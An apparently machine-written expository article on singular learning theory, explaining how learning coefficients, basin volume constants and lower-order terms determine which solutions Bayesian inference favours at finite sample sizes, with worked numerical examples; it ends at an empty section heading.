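# When basin volume outweighs the learning coefficient: which solutions Bayesian inference and training favour at finite data

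## How Bayesian inference weighs competing solutions

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe using results from algebraic geometry, is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which different parameter settings can produce the same predictions. Its best-known consequence is that, among solutions that fit the data equally well, Bayesian inference concentrates on the one with the smallest learning coefficient, given enough data. This coefficient measures how quickly good parameters become scarce as the required fit gets closer. With limited data, the overall size of the region around each solution also matters, and Bayesian inference can favour a solution with a larger region over one with a smaller coefficient.

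The choice between solutions has practical consequences. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that networks which agree on the training data may work by different mechanisms, and that a held-out test from the same source will not reveal which one a network uses, because the difference shows up only on unfamiliar inputs.

### From parameters to free energy

A statistical model with parameters w, a list of d numbers, assigns a probability p(x|w) to each possible observation x. In a neural network, the parameters are the weights. The training loss L_n(w) is the average of −log p(x|w) over the n training samples, and the loss L(w) is the same average over the distribution that generates the data. Mean squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses in deep learning, both have this form.

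Bayesian inference starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density that encodes how plausible each parameter setting is before any data arrive. The data then reweight it, and the result is the posterior:

p(w | data) = φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) / Z_n

Here Z_n is the integral of φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) over all parameters, and the free energy is F_n = −log Z_n. Z_n is the probability of the dataset under the model, averaged over the prior, so a low free energy means that the model and prior together predicted the data well. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) splits the free energy into the posterior average of n L_n(w), which measures misfit, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which measures how far the data narrowed the prior.

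We can divide the parameter space into regions called basins, one around each kind of solution. Some papers call them phases. Because Z_n is an integral, it is the sum of the integrals over the basins, and each basin's share of that sum is its share of the posterior. A basin's local free energy is minus the log of its integral. If basin A's local free energy is lower than basin B's by Δ, A holds e^Δ times as much of the posterior. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 5 means about 150 to 1. Bayesian inference therefore favours the solution whose basin has the lowest local free energy.

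Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, shows that with K basins the total free energy lies within log K of the lowest local free energy. This does not require n to be large. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, rescale the prior inside each basin to total one before computing the basin's free energy, then add minus the log of its prior mass as a separate constant. Below, the local free energy instead includes that mass.

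### The volume of nearly optimal parameters

A lower minimum loss reduces a basin's free energy, and so does a larger volume of parameters whose loss is close to that minimum. Let V(ε) be this volume, measured as the prior probability of the parameters in the basin whose loss is within ε of the minimum.

Levine works two small examples. In the first there is one parameter w, uniform on [−1, 1], with loss w². The loss is at most ε on an interval of length 2√ε, so with a prior density of 1/2, V(ε) = ε^(1/2). The second has two parameters, a and b, uniform on the square [−1, 1]², with loss a²b². This loss is zero along both axes, so its minimum is a cross instead of a point. The parameters within tolerance lie near the cross, where |ab| ≤ √ε, and integrating over that region gives

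V(ε) = ε^(1/2) (1 + ½ log(1/ε)),

which is of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε). Compare the ordinary bowl a² + b² on the same square, for which V(ε) = (π/4) ε. At ε = 0.01 less than 1% of the prior falls within tolerance of the bowl's minimum, against 33% for the cross. At ε = 0.0001 the figures are 0.008% and 5.6%.

All three follow one law. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold. The integer m is the multiplicity, and c is a constant. The interval has λ = 1/2 and m = 1, the cross has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, and the bowl has λ = 1 and m = 1. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) apply the definition to the neighbourhood of a single solution. They interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the good parameters each time the tolerance halves.

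Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives the law for complicated losses from a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka. The theorem guarantees that, near any point, a change of coordinates turns the excess loss into a product of even powers. Suppose coordinate u_j appears in that product with power 2k_j, while the prior and the stretching due to the change of coordinates together contribute a power h_j. Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates with that ratio. The loss a²b² is already in this form, and both coordinates have ratio 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For a²b⁴ the ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

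Redundant parameters lower λ. Suppose the loss near a minimum is a bowl in r of the d parameters and does not depend on the rest. As ε shrinks, the low-loss region narrows only in those r directions, so V(ε) falls like ε^(r/2) and λ is r/2 instead of d/2. In Levine's neural network example, a column of one weight matrix is zero, so the matching row of the matrix before it can change freely. Counting free directions is not always enough. At the centre of the cross, every second derivative of the loss is zero, so counting curved directions would give a dimension of zero, although the loss does change nearby. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an online introduction to the theory, uses a minimum of this kind to argue that the volume exponent is the right notion of dimension.

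### Watanabe's formula

Classical statistics covers regular models. A model is regular for a given data source if a single parameter setting minimises the loss and the loss curves upward in every direction there, meaning that the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) is positive definite. Otherwise it is singular. Regular models have λ = d/2 and m = 1. If the prior is positive at the minima, a singular model has λ of at most d/2, and often far less. Neural networks, mixture models, hidden Markov models and matrix factorisations are all singular.

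Watanabe's main theorem gives the free energy of both kinds as n grows:

F_n = n L_n(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1)

where w0 is a parameter that minimises the loss. A rough argument shows where the terms come from. A parameter whose loss exceeds the minimum by t pays a factor of about e^(−nt) in the posterior, so those within 1/n of the minimum keep most of their weight and those much further off keep almost none. The integral Z_n is therefore about exp(−n L_n(w0)) times V(1/n), give or take a constant factor. Put 1/n into the volume law, take minus the logarithm, and the first three terms appear.

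The first term, n L_n(w0), is the misfit that remains at the best parameter. It grows in proportion to n, so with enough data the posterior favours the solution with lower loss. The second, λ log n, penalises complexity. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on an ever smaller part of the prior, at a rate set by λ. The log log n term slightly reduces the total for minima like the cross. The last term, O_p(1), contains everything else, including −log c, which comes from the part of the basin's volume that does not change with n.

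When the model can represent the truth, the same coefficient also determines the expected error of the Bayesian prediction on new data. Measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, this error is λ/n to leading order, which is why λ is called the "learning coefficient".

Applying the formula to each basin separately gives the standard account of selection. Two basins of equal loss have the same first term, so their free energies differ by (λ_2 − λ_1) log n plus smaller terms, and the posterior odds in favour of the basin with the smaller coefficient, λ_1, grow like n^(λ_2 − λ_1). *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives the odds in this form, up to logarithmic factors, and notes that the prior affects them only through the ratio of its densities at the two solutions.

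Two solutions with the same loss L(w) can still make different predictions on typical data. Their values of n L_n then differ on any actual sample by an amount of order √n, which outgrows λ log n. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) shows that the expected free energy in this case has an additional term proportional to √n. Comparing learning coefficients therefore works cleanly only for solutions that make the same predictions on the data distribution, though they may differ outside it. The theorem also requires the loss to be an analytic function of the parameters, and the log-likelihood ratio between the best parameter and any other to have a variance bounded by a multiple of its mean.

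In small models, the predicted slope can appear even at small sample sizes. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, studied a mixture of two normal distributions with three unknown parameters. They estimated Z_n for each dataset using ten million draws from the prior, at sample sizes from 50 to 100. When the data came from a genuine two-component mixture, the theory predicted λ = 3/2, and the measured slope of the free energy against log n, after subtracting the misfit, was 1.49. When the data came from a single normal distribution, which makes the second component redundant, the theory predicted 3/4 and the measured slope was 0.81. The complexity penalty was therefore about half as large, although the model and its parameter count were the same. These runs test the slope of the free energy but not its intercept.

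### Three things called flatness

Machine-learning researchers have long suspected that "flat" minima generalise well, but "flat" can mean at least three things. The first is small curvature, usually measured by the largest eigenvalue or the trace of the Hessian. The second is large volume, meaning a high V(ε) at some chosen tolerance ε. The third is a small λ, meaning that V(ε) falls slowly as ε shrinks.

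In a regular model λ is d/2 at every minimum, so basin volumes differ only through the constant c, which depends on the curvature. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, describe this as the classical situation, in which log c is the meaningful quantity. In singular models, curvature, λ and volume can rank basins differently. For example, with one parameter w uniform on [−1, 1], the loss 10,000 w⁴ is flatter than the loss w² by both curvature and λ, since its curvature at the minimum is zero and its λ is 1/4 rather than 1/2. But at ε = 0.01 its basin has volume 0.03, compared with 0.1 for w². The order reverses below ε = 0.0001, and at ε = 10^(−8) the quartic basin is ten times larger. With n samples the relevant tolerance is about 1/n, so the basin with the smaller λ has the smaller volume until n reaches roughly 10,000.

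*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) exposed a more basic defect in curvature and raw volume. Its argument concerns networks of rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α changes the Hessian but not the function the network computes. At any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, a suitable choice of α can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

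Raw volume also fails to rank minima by flatness. If the two layers have different numbers of weights, the rescaling multiplies the volume of a small region of good parameters by a power of α that can be made arbitrarily large. If they have the same number, repeated rescaling produces infinitely many separate copies of the region, all with the same volume. Dinh and colleagues prove that in both cases the connected region of nearly constant loss around any minimum with non-zero layers has infinite volume, so all such minima are equally flat by this measure.

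This is why V(ε) has to be a prior probability. A prior has total mass one, so the endless copies have a finite total probability. Changing coordinates also leaves the probability of a given set of networks the same, because the density changes along with the coordinates. Lau and colleagues define V(ε) as plain volume inside a small ball around the solution, while *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) weights it by the prior. Both definitions give the same λ, provided the prior is smooth and positive near the solution, but they can give very different relative sizes for two basins. For example, under a standard Gaussian prior, a solution whose squared distance from the origin is larger by 10 has a prior density about 150 times lower.

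The objection does not affect the coefficient itself. Lau and colleagues prove that λ does not change under any smooth, invertible change of variables near the solution, and Furman and Lau found that numerical estimates of it can also withstand rescaling. The choice of prior can still change λ. Watanabe notes that Jeffreys' prior, which was designed to be independent of coordinates, vanishes at singularities and raises λ to d/2 or more. Otherwise λ is the most robust of the three measures, but it is robust because it excludes c, which still contributes to the free energy at every finite n.

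### A bounded remainder need not be small

The notation O_p(1) means "bounded in probability": for any small probability δ, there is a number M such that, for all large enough n, the remainder exceeds M in size with probability less than δ. M can be 2 or 2,000. The theorem guarantees that λ log n eventually outgrows the remainder, but does not give a sample size by which this has happened. The logarithm also grows slowly. Suppose two basins have equal loss and learning coefficients that differ by 1/2. At n = 10,000, that difference changes the posterior odds by a factor of 100, so a hundredfold difference in c and the other constant factors in the opposite direction cancels it. If the constant factors favour the basin with the larger learning coefficient by more than that, volume outweighs the learning coefficient, and that basin's solution has the lower free energy at this n although its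 loss is no lower.

Papers that apply the theory handle the lower-order terms in different ways. *Patterning* (2026) states without qualification that the coefficient determines which algorithm the posterior favours among alternatives of equal loss. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) derives its trade-off between loss and complexity by assuming that the lower-order terms of the competing solutions cancel. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) acknowledges that these terms can matter a good deal at low n, but leaves them out. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which studies the learning of small computer programs, expects some of the lower-order terms to play a significant role and treats λ as a starting point.

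The omission is understandable. A Gaussian integral gives the missing constant in regular models, but Drton and Plummer write that the remainder in singular models is generally very difficult to estimate, and they knew of no successful attempt in the models statisticians use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a "fundamental tension" in using a formula for infinite n to compare basins at finite n, and they doubt that theory alone can easily settle when the practice is valid. Watanabe writes that for deep networks, even a huge sample is far from infinite. The theorem does not show that the remainder is small compared with λ log n at the sample size actually available.

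## What the theorems say about the terms that do not grow

Watanabe's formula groups all terms that stay bounded as n grows into one remainder. Statisticians have long known this remainder almost exactly for regular models. For singular models, the volume law V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1) gives the main part of the remainder. In simple cases, this is enough to calculate how much data it takes for a basin with a smaller learning coefficient to outweigh one with a larger volume.

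### The constant in a regular model

Suppose a basin has a regular minimum at w0, and let I be the Hessian there, which is the Fisher information matrix when the model can represent the truth. Given enough data, almost all of the basin's posterior weight comes from a small neighbourhood of ŵ, the parameter that best fits the training sample. The prior density barely changes across that neighbourhood and the training loss is close to a quadratic bowl, so the basin's part of Z_n is a Gaussian integral:

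∫ φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) dw ≈ φ(w0) exp(−n L_n(ŵ)) (2π/n)^(d/2) (det I)^(−1/2)

Minus the logarithm of this is the free energy:

F_n ≈ n L_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log(n/2π) + ½ log det I − log φ(w0)

Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation. Drton and Plummer put its error at order n^(−1/2), so it includes every term of constant size. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) cites the last three terms as an upper bound, for large n, on the average of F_n − n L_n(w0).

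David MacKay called φ(w0) (2π/n)^(d/2) (det I)^(−1/2) the "Occam factor". It is roughly the fraction of the prior probability on parameters that remain plausible after seeing the data. For the loss w² with w uniform on [−1, 1], φ is 1/2 and I is 2, so the factor is ½√(π/n), or 2.8% at n = 1,000. The factor is smaller for sharper minima, because they have a larger determinant, and for minima where the prior density is low.

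A change of coordinates multiplies φ and √(det I) by the same factor, so the constant depends only on their ratio. Under Jeffreys' prior, whose density is proportional to √(det I), this ratio is the same at every regular parameter. Two regular minima of equal loss in the same model therefore have equal constants, whatever their curvature. The constant is then the log of the integral of √(det I) over the whole model, minus (d/2) log 2π. Vijay Balasubramanian (1997) interpreted that integral as a count of the distinguishable distributions the model contains. The claim that "wide basins win" in regular models therefore depends partly on the prior.

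Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman proposed the unit-information prior, which nearly removes the constant. It is a normal distribution carrying as much information as one observation, so its covariance is the inverse of I. If it is centred at w0, its density there is (2π)^(−d/2) √(det I), and the constant terms cancel, leaving only (d/2) log n. If it is centred at another point μ, the remaining constant is ½(w0 − μ)ᵀ I (w0 − μ). This is one justification for Gideon Schwarz's Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores a model by its best log-likelihood minus (d/2) log n and ignores the constant. The unit-information prior helps less with competing basins inside one network, because the network has a single prior and a single normal distribution cannot match the curvature at every solution.

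### The constant in a singular model

If the loss is flat to second order in some direction, det I is zero and the Laplace approximation gives an infinite volume. The volume law avoids the problem. Ignore sampling noise for the moment, and let t be the amount by which a parameter's loss exceeds the basin's minimum. Each parameter then has weight e^(−nt), apart from a common factor for the minimum loss, so the basin's total weight is the integral of e^(−nt) against dV(t). Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, writes it in this form, as the Laplace transform of the volume density. Integrating by parts and substituting t = s/n gives

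∫ e^(−nt) dV(t) = ∫ e^(−s) V(s/n) ds ≈ c n^(−λ) ∫ e^(−s) s^λ (log n − log s)^(m−1) ds

For large n, log s is negligible beside log n. The integral of e^(−s) s^λ that remains is the gamma function Γ(λ+1), which extends the factorial to fractions. The basin's weight is therefore

C n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), with C = c Γ(λ+1)

and its local free energy contains the term −log C, which does not change with n. C is the basin's volume constant. The regular result is a special case: there the low-loss region is an ellipsoid, whose volume formula has Γ(d/2+1) in the denominator. The gamma functions cancel, leaving C = φ(w0) (2π)^(d/2) (det I)^(−1/2).

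When the minima form a curve or surface, C also measures how much of that curve or surface the basin contains. For example, if the loss equals x² for every value of a second parameter y, doubling the length of the interval y can range over, at the same prior density, doubles C and leaves λ at 1/2. Redundancy in a network therefore lowers λ by adding free directions and raises C by giving more room to move along them.

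Lin also gives formulas for the lower-order terms of the expansion, which show how slowly the leading term can come to dominate. For the cross-shaped loss a²b² on the square [−1, 1]², the weight is (√π/4) n^(−1/2) (log n + 1.96), up to exponentially small corrections. The leading term, which omits the 1.96, accounts for 78% of the weight at n = 1,000 and 88% at n = 1,000,000.

Lin also shows that a region's borders can affect the learning coefficient λ when they pass through a singular point. For the function xy² near the origin, λ is 2/3 on the wedge 0 ≤ x ≤ y but 1/2 on the wedge 0 ≤ y ≤ x. A careless division of parameter space into basins could therefore change λ. Chen and colleagues avoid this by requiring each region's best parameter to lie in its interior.

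Real samples add noise. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, by Shuya Nagayasu and Watanabe, gives the general expression, in which this noise changes e^(−nt) to exp(−nt + √(nt) ξ(u)). The variable u is a position on the set of minima, after the change of coordinates that simplifies the loss, and ξ is a random function that approaches a Gaussian process. The noise multiplies the basin's weight by a random factor that neither grows nor vanishes as n increases.

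For a regular model, Levine gives the limit of the remainder as a constant minus half of a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom. That variable measures how much better ŵ fits the sample than w0 does. Half of it has mean d/2 and standard deviation √(d/2). In singular models, the limit's distribution is less convenient and depends on the geometry.

### The crossover sample size

Take two basins with equal loss and equal multiplicity. Let A be the one with the smaller learning coefficient and B the one with the larger. Leaving out the random factors, the posterior odds in favour of B are

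(C_B/C_A) n^(−(λ_B − λ_A))

The odds reach one at the crossover sample size

n* = (C_B/C_A)^(1/(λ_B − λ_A))

B has the lower free energy below n*, where volume outweighs the learning coefficient, and A has the lower free energy above it. If C_B is no larger than C_A, n* is at most 1, so the ordering does not reverse as n grows.

n* is very sensitive to the ratio of volume constants, which is squared when the learning coefficients differ by 1/2 and raised to the tenth power when they differ by 1/10. If A has the 150-to-1 disadvantage in prior density from the earlier Gaussian example, a difference of 1/2 in the coefficients turns it into a factor of about 22,000 in n*. With the same coefficients, a random shift of 1 in the free energy difference changes n* by a factor of 7.4. So n* is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate, and its formula assumes that both basins already follow their volume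 laws at that n.

For a first example, take one parameter and two well-separated minima, with the same flat prior density p around each. At a distance x from the minimum, the excess loss is 10,000x⁴ in A and 0.1x² in B, so λ is 1/4 in A and 1/2 in B. The excess loss in A is at most ε when |x| ≤ ε^(1/4)/10, and in B when |x| ≤ √(10ε). Therefore

V_A(ε) = 0.2 p ε^(1/4) and V_B(ε) = 6.32 p ε^(1/2)

Multiplying by Γ(5/4) ≈ 0.906 and Γ(3/2) ≈ 0.886 gives C_A ≈ 0.181p and C_B ≈ 5.60p. The ratio C_B/C_A is 30.92, and its fourth power is about 914,000. At n = 1,000 the posterior favours the quadratic basin by 5.5 to 1, although both basins have the same loss and the quadratic basin's learning coefficient is twice as large.

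The same quartic had a crossover near n = 10,000 against the loss x². Dividing the quadratic's curvature by ten widens its basin by a factor of √10 and raises the crossover a hundredfold. A flatness measure based on the Hessian would rank the two basins incorrectly at every n up to 914,000, because the quartic has no curvature at its minimum.

For a second example, suppose the loss rises quadratically in the same 1,000 directions in both basins, and B is 1% wider in each. The loss in B also rises in one further direction, so λ_B − λ_A = 1/2, and the other constant factors are equal. Then C_B/C_A is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and squaring it gives a crossover at about 4 × 10⁸.

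| Sample size n | Odds for B, quadratic against quartic | Odds for B, 1% wider in 1,000 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 660 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 210 |
| 100,000 | 1.7 | 66 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.98 | 21 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.31 | 2.1 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

A 1% difference in width is too small to notice in any single direction, but over 1,000 directions it decides the outcome at most realistic sample sizes. Small changes in this difference also greatly change n*, which is about 7 if B is 0.1% wider and about 10^17 if B is 2% wider.

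In general, the log of the crossover n* is the number of shared directions times the log of the width ratio, divided by the difference in λ. When the difference in λ is large, the solution with the smaller λ is therefore favoured even at small n. If B had 100 further directions in which its loss rises instead of one, λ_B − λ_A would be 50 and n* would fall to 1.2. Volume matters when the difference in λ is small compared with the log width ratio summed over the shared directions. Watanabe's theorem does not determine how often that happens in neural networks.

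Sampling noise can matter in the second example too. If the noise in the two basins were independent, the difference between their random terms would have a standard deviation of about 32, while B's greater width contributes only log 21,000 ≈ 10. The posterior would then often favour whichever basin fit the sample's noise better. But the noise largely cancels if small moves in either basin change the network's predictions in the same ways.

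### Energy, entropy and the regular formula

In physics terms, these calculations describe a competition between energy and entropy, where the loss is the energy and the log of volume is the entropy. Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied this picture to neural networks in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*. In their account, having little data acts like a high temperature, so a wide minimum can be preferable to a deeper but narrower one.

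Chen and colleagues object that this work lacks a theoretical justification because it applies the Laplace approximation where it does not hold. For example, the Hessian of the quartic basin is zero, so the approximation gives the basin infinite volume and the whole posterior at every n, whereas the exact integral gives it about 15% at n = 1,000. Adding a small positive number δ to the Hessian makes the estimated volume finite but proportional to 1/√δ, so the estimate depends on an arbitrary choice.

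The objection is to the formula for the entropy. The competition itself is real, and Chen and colleagues regard the free energy formula of singular learning theory as the correct way to describe it.

*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes that stochastic gradient descent (SGD, training by small steps on random batches of data) at a fixed learning rate minimises U − TS. Here U stands for the average training loss, S measures how widely the weights are spread out (their entropy), and the temperature T goes up with the learning rate. This formulation does not need the Laplace approximation. Under a flat prior, the Bayesian posterior minimises the same expression with T = 1/n. If the hypothesis about SGD is right, changing the learning rate could switch the preferred basin even when the dataset stays the same. The theorems on C do not imply this hypothesis.

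### When the losses differ, and when the units change

If the losses are not equal, the basins change places where

n ΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0

Each Δ is B's value minus A's, and Δc includes −log(C_B/C_A). Chen and colleagues use an approximation of this form to study how the posterior of a small network moves from five-sided to six-sided solutions. They absorb the prior volume and all terms of order log log n or lower into c, which they treat as effectively constant.

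The equation can have two solutions. Suppose Δλ = 1/2, C_B/C_A = 10, and B's loss is lower by 0.001. B has the lower free energy until n is about 130, because of its larger volume. A then leads until n is about 1,270, after which B leads for good because it fits better. A's advantage is greatest at n = 500, where the odds in its favour are only 1.4 to 1. If B's loss is lower by 0.002 instead, A never leads, although its learning coefficient is smaller. An experimenter who saw B at every sample size could easily attribute this to its lower loss alone, but A would have led over a range of sample sizes if C_A and C_B had been equal.

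If B's loss is instead higher by 0.001, with the other numbers unchanged, B's volume has to outweigh both a worse fit and a larger learning coefficient. The posterior still gives B more probability until n is about 84.

It is tempting to ask what share of a basin's complexity comes from λ log n and what share from the constant. The answer depends on the unit in which we count data. Suppose we count in batches of 100 observations, so that n = 100N. Then

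λ log n = λ log N + λ log 100

and the last term joins the constant. For λ = 1,000 this moves about 4,600 units of free energy from one term to the other without changing the posterior. In the example with the quartic, the ratio of volume constants falls from 30.9 to 9.8, and the crossover moves from 914,000 observations to 9,140 batches, which is the same amount of data. If we took 914,000 observations as the unit, the constants would be equal and the learning coefficients would seem to decide everything.

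The unit-information prior has the same limitation, since it removes the constant only if we count data in single observations. Only the whole difference in free energy, at a stated amount of data, does not depend on the choice of unit.

### What else competes with log n

When the multiplicities differ, the log log n term enters the comparison. It grows very slowly. Between n = 1,000 and n = 10⁹, log n rises from 6.9 to 20.7, but log log n rises only from 1.9 to 3.0. Over such a range it behaves almost like a constant, which supports Chen and colleagues' decision to treat it as one. It can still be large enough to change which solution is ahead. If C_A = C_B, λ_B exceeds λ_A by 1/4, and B's multiplicity is higher by one, then by the leading terms alone B stays ahead until n is about 5,500.

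The fit can also contribute a similar term. Drton and Plummer replace the loss at the true distribution with the loss at the best-fitting parameter, which is harmless when the two differ by a bounded amount. In Gaussian mixtures with an unbounded parameter space, the difference can grow like log log n, the same order as the multiplicity term.

Fluctuations of order √n between equally good solutions that make different predictions can more easily outweigh a difference in learning coefficients. For two such solutions, the difference in n L_n is a random walk, a sum of n independent terms with mean zero. If each term has a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum at n = 10,000 has a standard deviation of 10, while a difference of 1/2 in the learning coefficients contributes (1/2) log n ≈ 4.6. Which solution has more posterior mass then depends largely on chance variation in the sample, and it can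 change as more data arrive.

Nagayasu and Watanabe derive the expected free energy for this case:

E[F_n] = n L(w0) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1)

With two optimal distributions, μ is the standard deviation of one term of the random walk divided by √(2π). The minus sign appears because the posterior can concentrate on whichever distribution fits the sample better. The coefficient λ̂ is an average of the basins' learning coefficients, each weighted by the probability that its distribution fits best, and m̂ is the same average of the multiplicities. The smallest coefficient therefore gets no special weight, even in the limit.

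Their test case is a curve that rises, stays level and then falls, which the model must fit with a single S-shaped step. The best step can follow either the rise or the fall, and both are equally good on average. At sample sizes from 100 to 600, with at least 10,000 simulated datasets at each size, the measured free energy differed from the formula by a roughly constant amount, which is the O(1) term they did not calculate.

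In an earlier example of Watanabe's, the best distribution is unique, but a term of order n^(1/3) still appears because the log-likelihood ratio varies too much compared with its mean. Such terms vanish when the competing solutions make the same predictions on the data distribution and the model can represent the truth.

### A criterion that leaves the constant out

To choose between statistical models using learning coefficients, Drton and Plummer first had to deal with a circularity, because a model's coefficient depends on the true distribution, which the statistician is trying to find. In reduced-rank regression, for instance, the task is to find the rank of a matrix that links predictors to responses. With five responses and three predictors, the rank-3 model has a learning coefficient of 9/2 if the true matrix is zero, and 15/2 if it has rank 3.

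Their singular Bayesian information criterion, sBIC, averages over the possibilities. For each candidate model i, and each submodel j that might contain the truth, they compute

L'_ij = (maximum likelihood of model i) × n^(−λ_ij) (log n)^(m_ij − 1)

They then average these scores over j, weighting each submodel by its own approximate evidence. This produces a system of equations, which they solve from the smallest model upward. Each step requires solving a quadratic equation with one positive root. The criterion is the logarithm of the solution, and in a regular model it equals the ordinary BIC.

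The formula for L'_ij omits the volume constant, which amounts to setting C to one for every model. Drton and Plummer prove that, for models containing the truth, sBIC differs from the log evidence by a term bounded in probability. So sBIC corrects BIC's growth rate but, like BIC, leaves out the constant. The prior on the parameters affects sBIC only through the learning coefficients.

One of their own examples shows how much this can matter. The task is to infer how many hidden factors drive changes in six exchange rates, with n = 143. Earlier Monte Carlo calculations had used two slightly different priors. One gave probabilities of 0.88 for two factors and 0.12 for three, and the other gave 0.98 and 0.02. The odds moved from about 7 to 1 to about 49 to 1, a shift of 1.9 in free energy. At this sample size, a difference of 0.4 in the learning coefficients would have the same effect. The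 probabilities from sBIC were still closer to the Monte Carlo values than those from BIC, which put too much probability on two factors. Using the right coefficient therefore helped, but a modest change of prior was of comparable importance.

A prior that vanishes or grows sharply at the singularities can also change the coefficient itself. Drton and Plummer simulated surveys with eight yes/no questions and four hidden groups of respondents, using upper bounds in place of exact coefficients. The bounds depend on a parameter that controls how much prior weight goes to nearly empty groups. With 500 respondents, the criterion gave the right number of groups in 97 of 100 datasets when the parameter was 4, and in 1 of 100 when it was 1.5.

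In other tests sBIC does well without the constant. Drton and Plummer simulated regressions with ten responses, fifteen predictors and a true rank of 5. At n = 300, sBIC selected the right rank in the vast majority of 200 runs, while BIC nearly always selected 3 or 4. At n = 1,000, both selected the right rank in almost every run. Drton and Plummer also tried Watanabe's WBIC, which estimates the free energy by sampling and therefore needs an explicit prior. The ranks it selected varied more, though they expected a better-tuned prior to improve the results. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) proposes another criterion, intended to be more stable than sBIC and WBIC.

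However, a penalty can pick the true model in the limit and still estimate the evidence poorly at a given n, so we can infer little about the constant from its success. Drton and Plummer point out that many different penalties pick the true model in the limit, including versions of sBIC whose coefficients are only bounds. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves that the ordinary BIC penalty can do so in factor analysis, and adds that the model BIC recovers need not be the one that singular Bayesian complexity favours.

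A better approximation would have to stay accurate as the true distribution changes. Watanabe's theorem describes the limit as n grows with the true distribution fixed. At a finite n, the evidence varies continuously with the true distribution, but the learning coefficient jumps, so the constant must compensate. For example, with loss x⁴ + δx² and prior density p, the learning coefficient is 1/2 for every positive δ, and the volume constant is p√(π/δ), which grows without limit as δ shrinks. At δ = 0, the learning coefficient drops to 1/4.

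Drton and Plummer write that following such a change would require "uniform" expansions, which hold across a range of true distributions at once. They knew of none in the statistical literature and expected them to be much harder to find than the learning coefficients.

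## Solvable models in which the limit arrives late

The crossover formula assumes that both basins already follow their volume laws at the given sample size. If the loss in a basin rises only slightly in many directions, this assumption can fail for any dataset of realistic size. The basin's free energy then grows more slowly than λ log n, and a solution with a large learning coefficient can remain favoured even at large sample sizes. A few models are simple enough to show at what sample size the slope of the free energy against log n reaches λ.

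### A dimension that depends on n

Leaving sampling noise aside, the complexity part of a basin's free energy is

G(n) = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−n[L(w) − L(w0)]) dw

The effective dimension at scale n, written λ(n), is the slope of G(n) against log n. Differentiating gives

λ(n) = n × (posterior average of L(w) − L(w0))

This tends to λ as n grows. Like λ, it counts an ordinary direction as 1/2.

Consider a single direction x with a standard normal prior and excess loss ½hx², where h is the curvature. The integral is (1 + nh)^(−1/2), so

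G(n) = ½ log(1 + nh) and λ(n) = ½ nh/(1 + nh)

The direction contributes almost nothing while n is far below 1/h. It contributes 1/4 at n = 1/h and 0.45 at n = 10/h. A direction with a curvature of one in a million therefore contributes almost nothing at a thousand samples, although it adds 1/2 to λ. With prior variance τ², the threshold becomes 1/(hτ²), so a wider prior makes the direction count at smaller n.

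The contributions of independent directions add up, which can reverse the ranking of two basins. Suppose basins A and B have the same minimum loss. In A, the loss has curvature 1 in ten directions and does not depend on the others, so λ_A = 5. In B, it has curvature 1 in five directions and 10^(−6) in another twenty, so λ_B = 12.5.

| n | λ_A(n) | λ_B(n) | Odds for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3 × 10⁷ |
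| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10¹² |
| 100,000,000 | 5.0 | 12.4 | 0.9 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 10^(−15) |

B leads until n is almost 100 million. At n = 1,000, B's effective dimension is half of A's, although its learning coefficient is 2.5 times A's.

The volume constants describe the same shallow directions in another way. C_B/C_A is 10⁶⁰ and the learning coefficients differ by 7.5, so the crossover formula gives n* = 10⁸, which is very nearly right. But a basin's constant is informative only once its slope has settled. At n = 1,000 the constants give odds of 3 × 10³⁷ instead of 3 × 10⁷, because the volume law assigns B more volume than the whole prior contains.

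### Linear models that settle early

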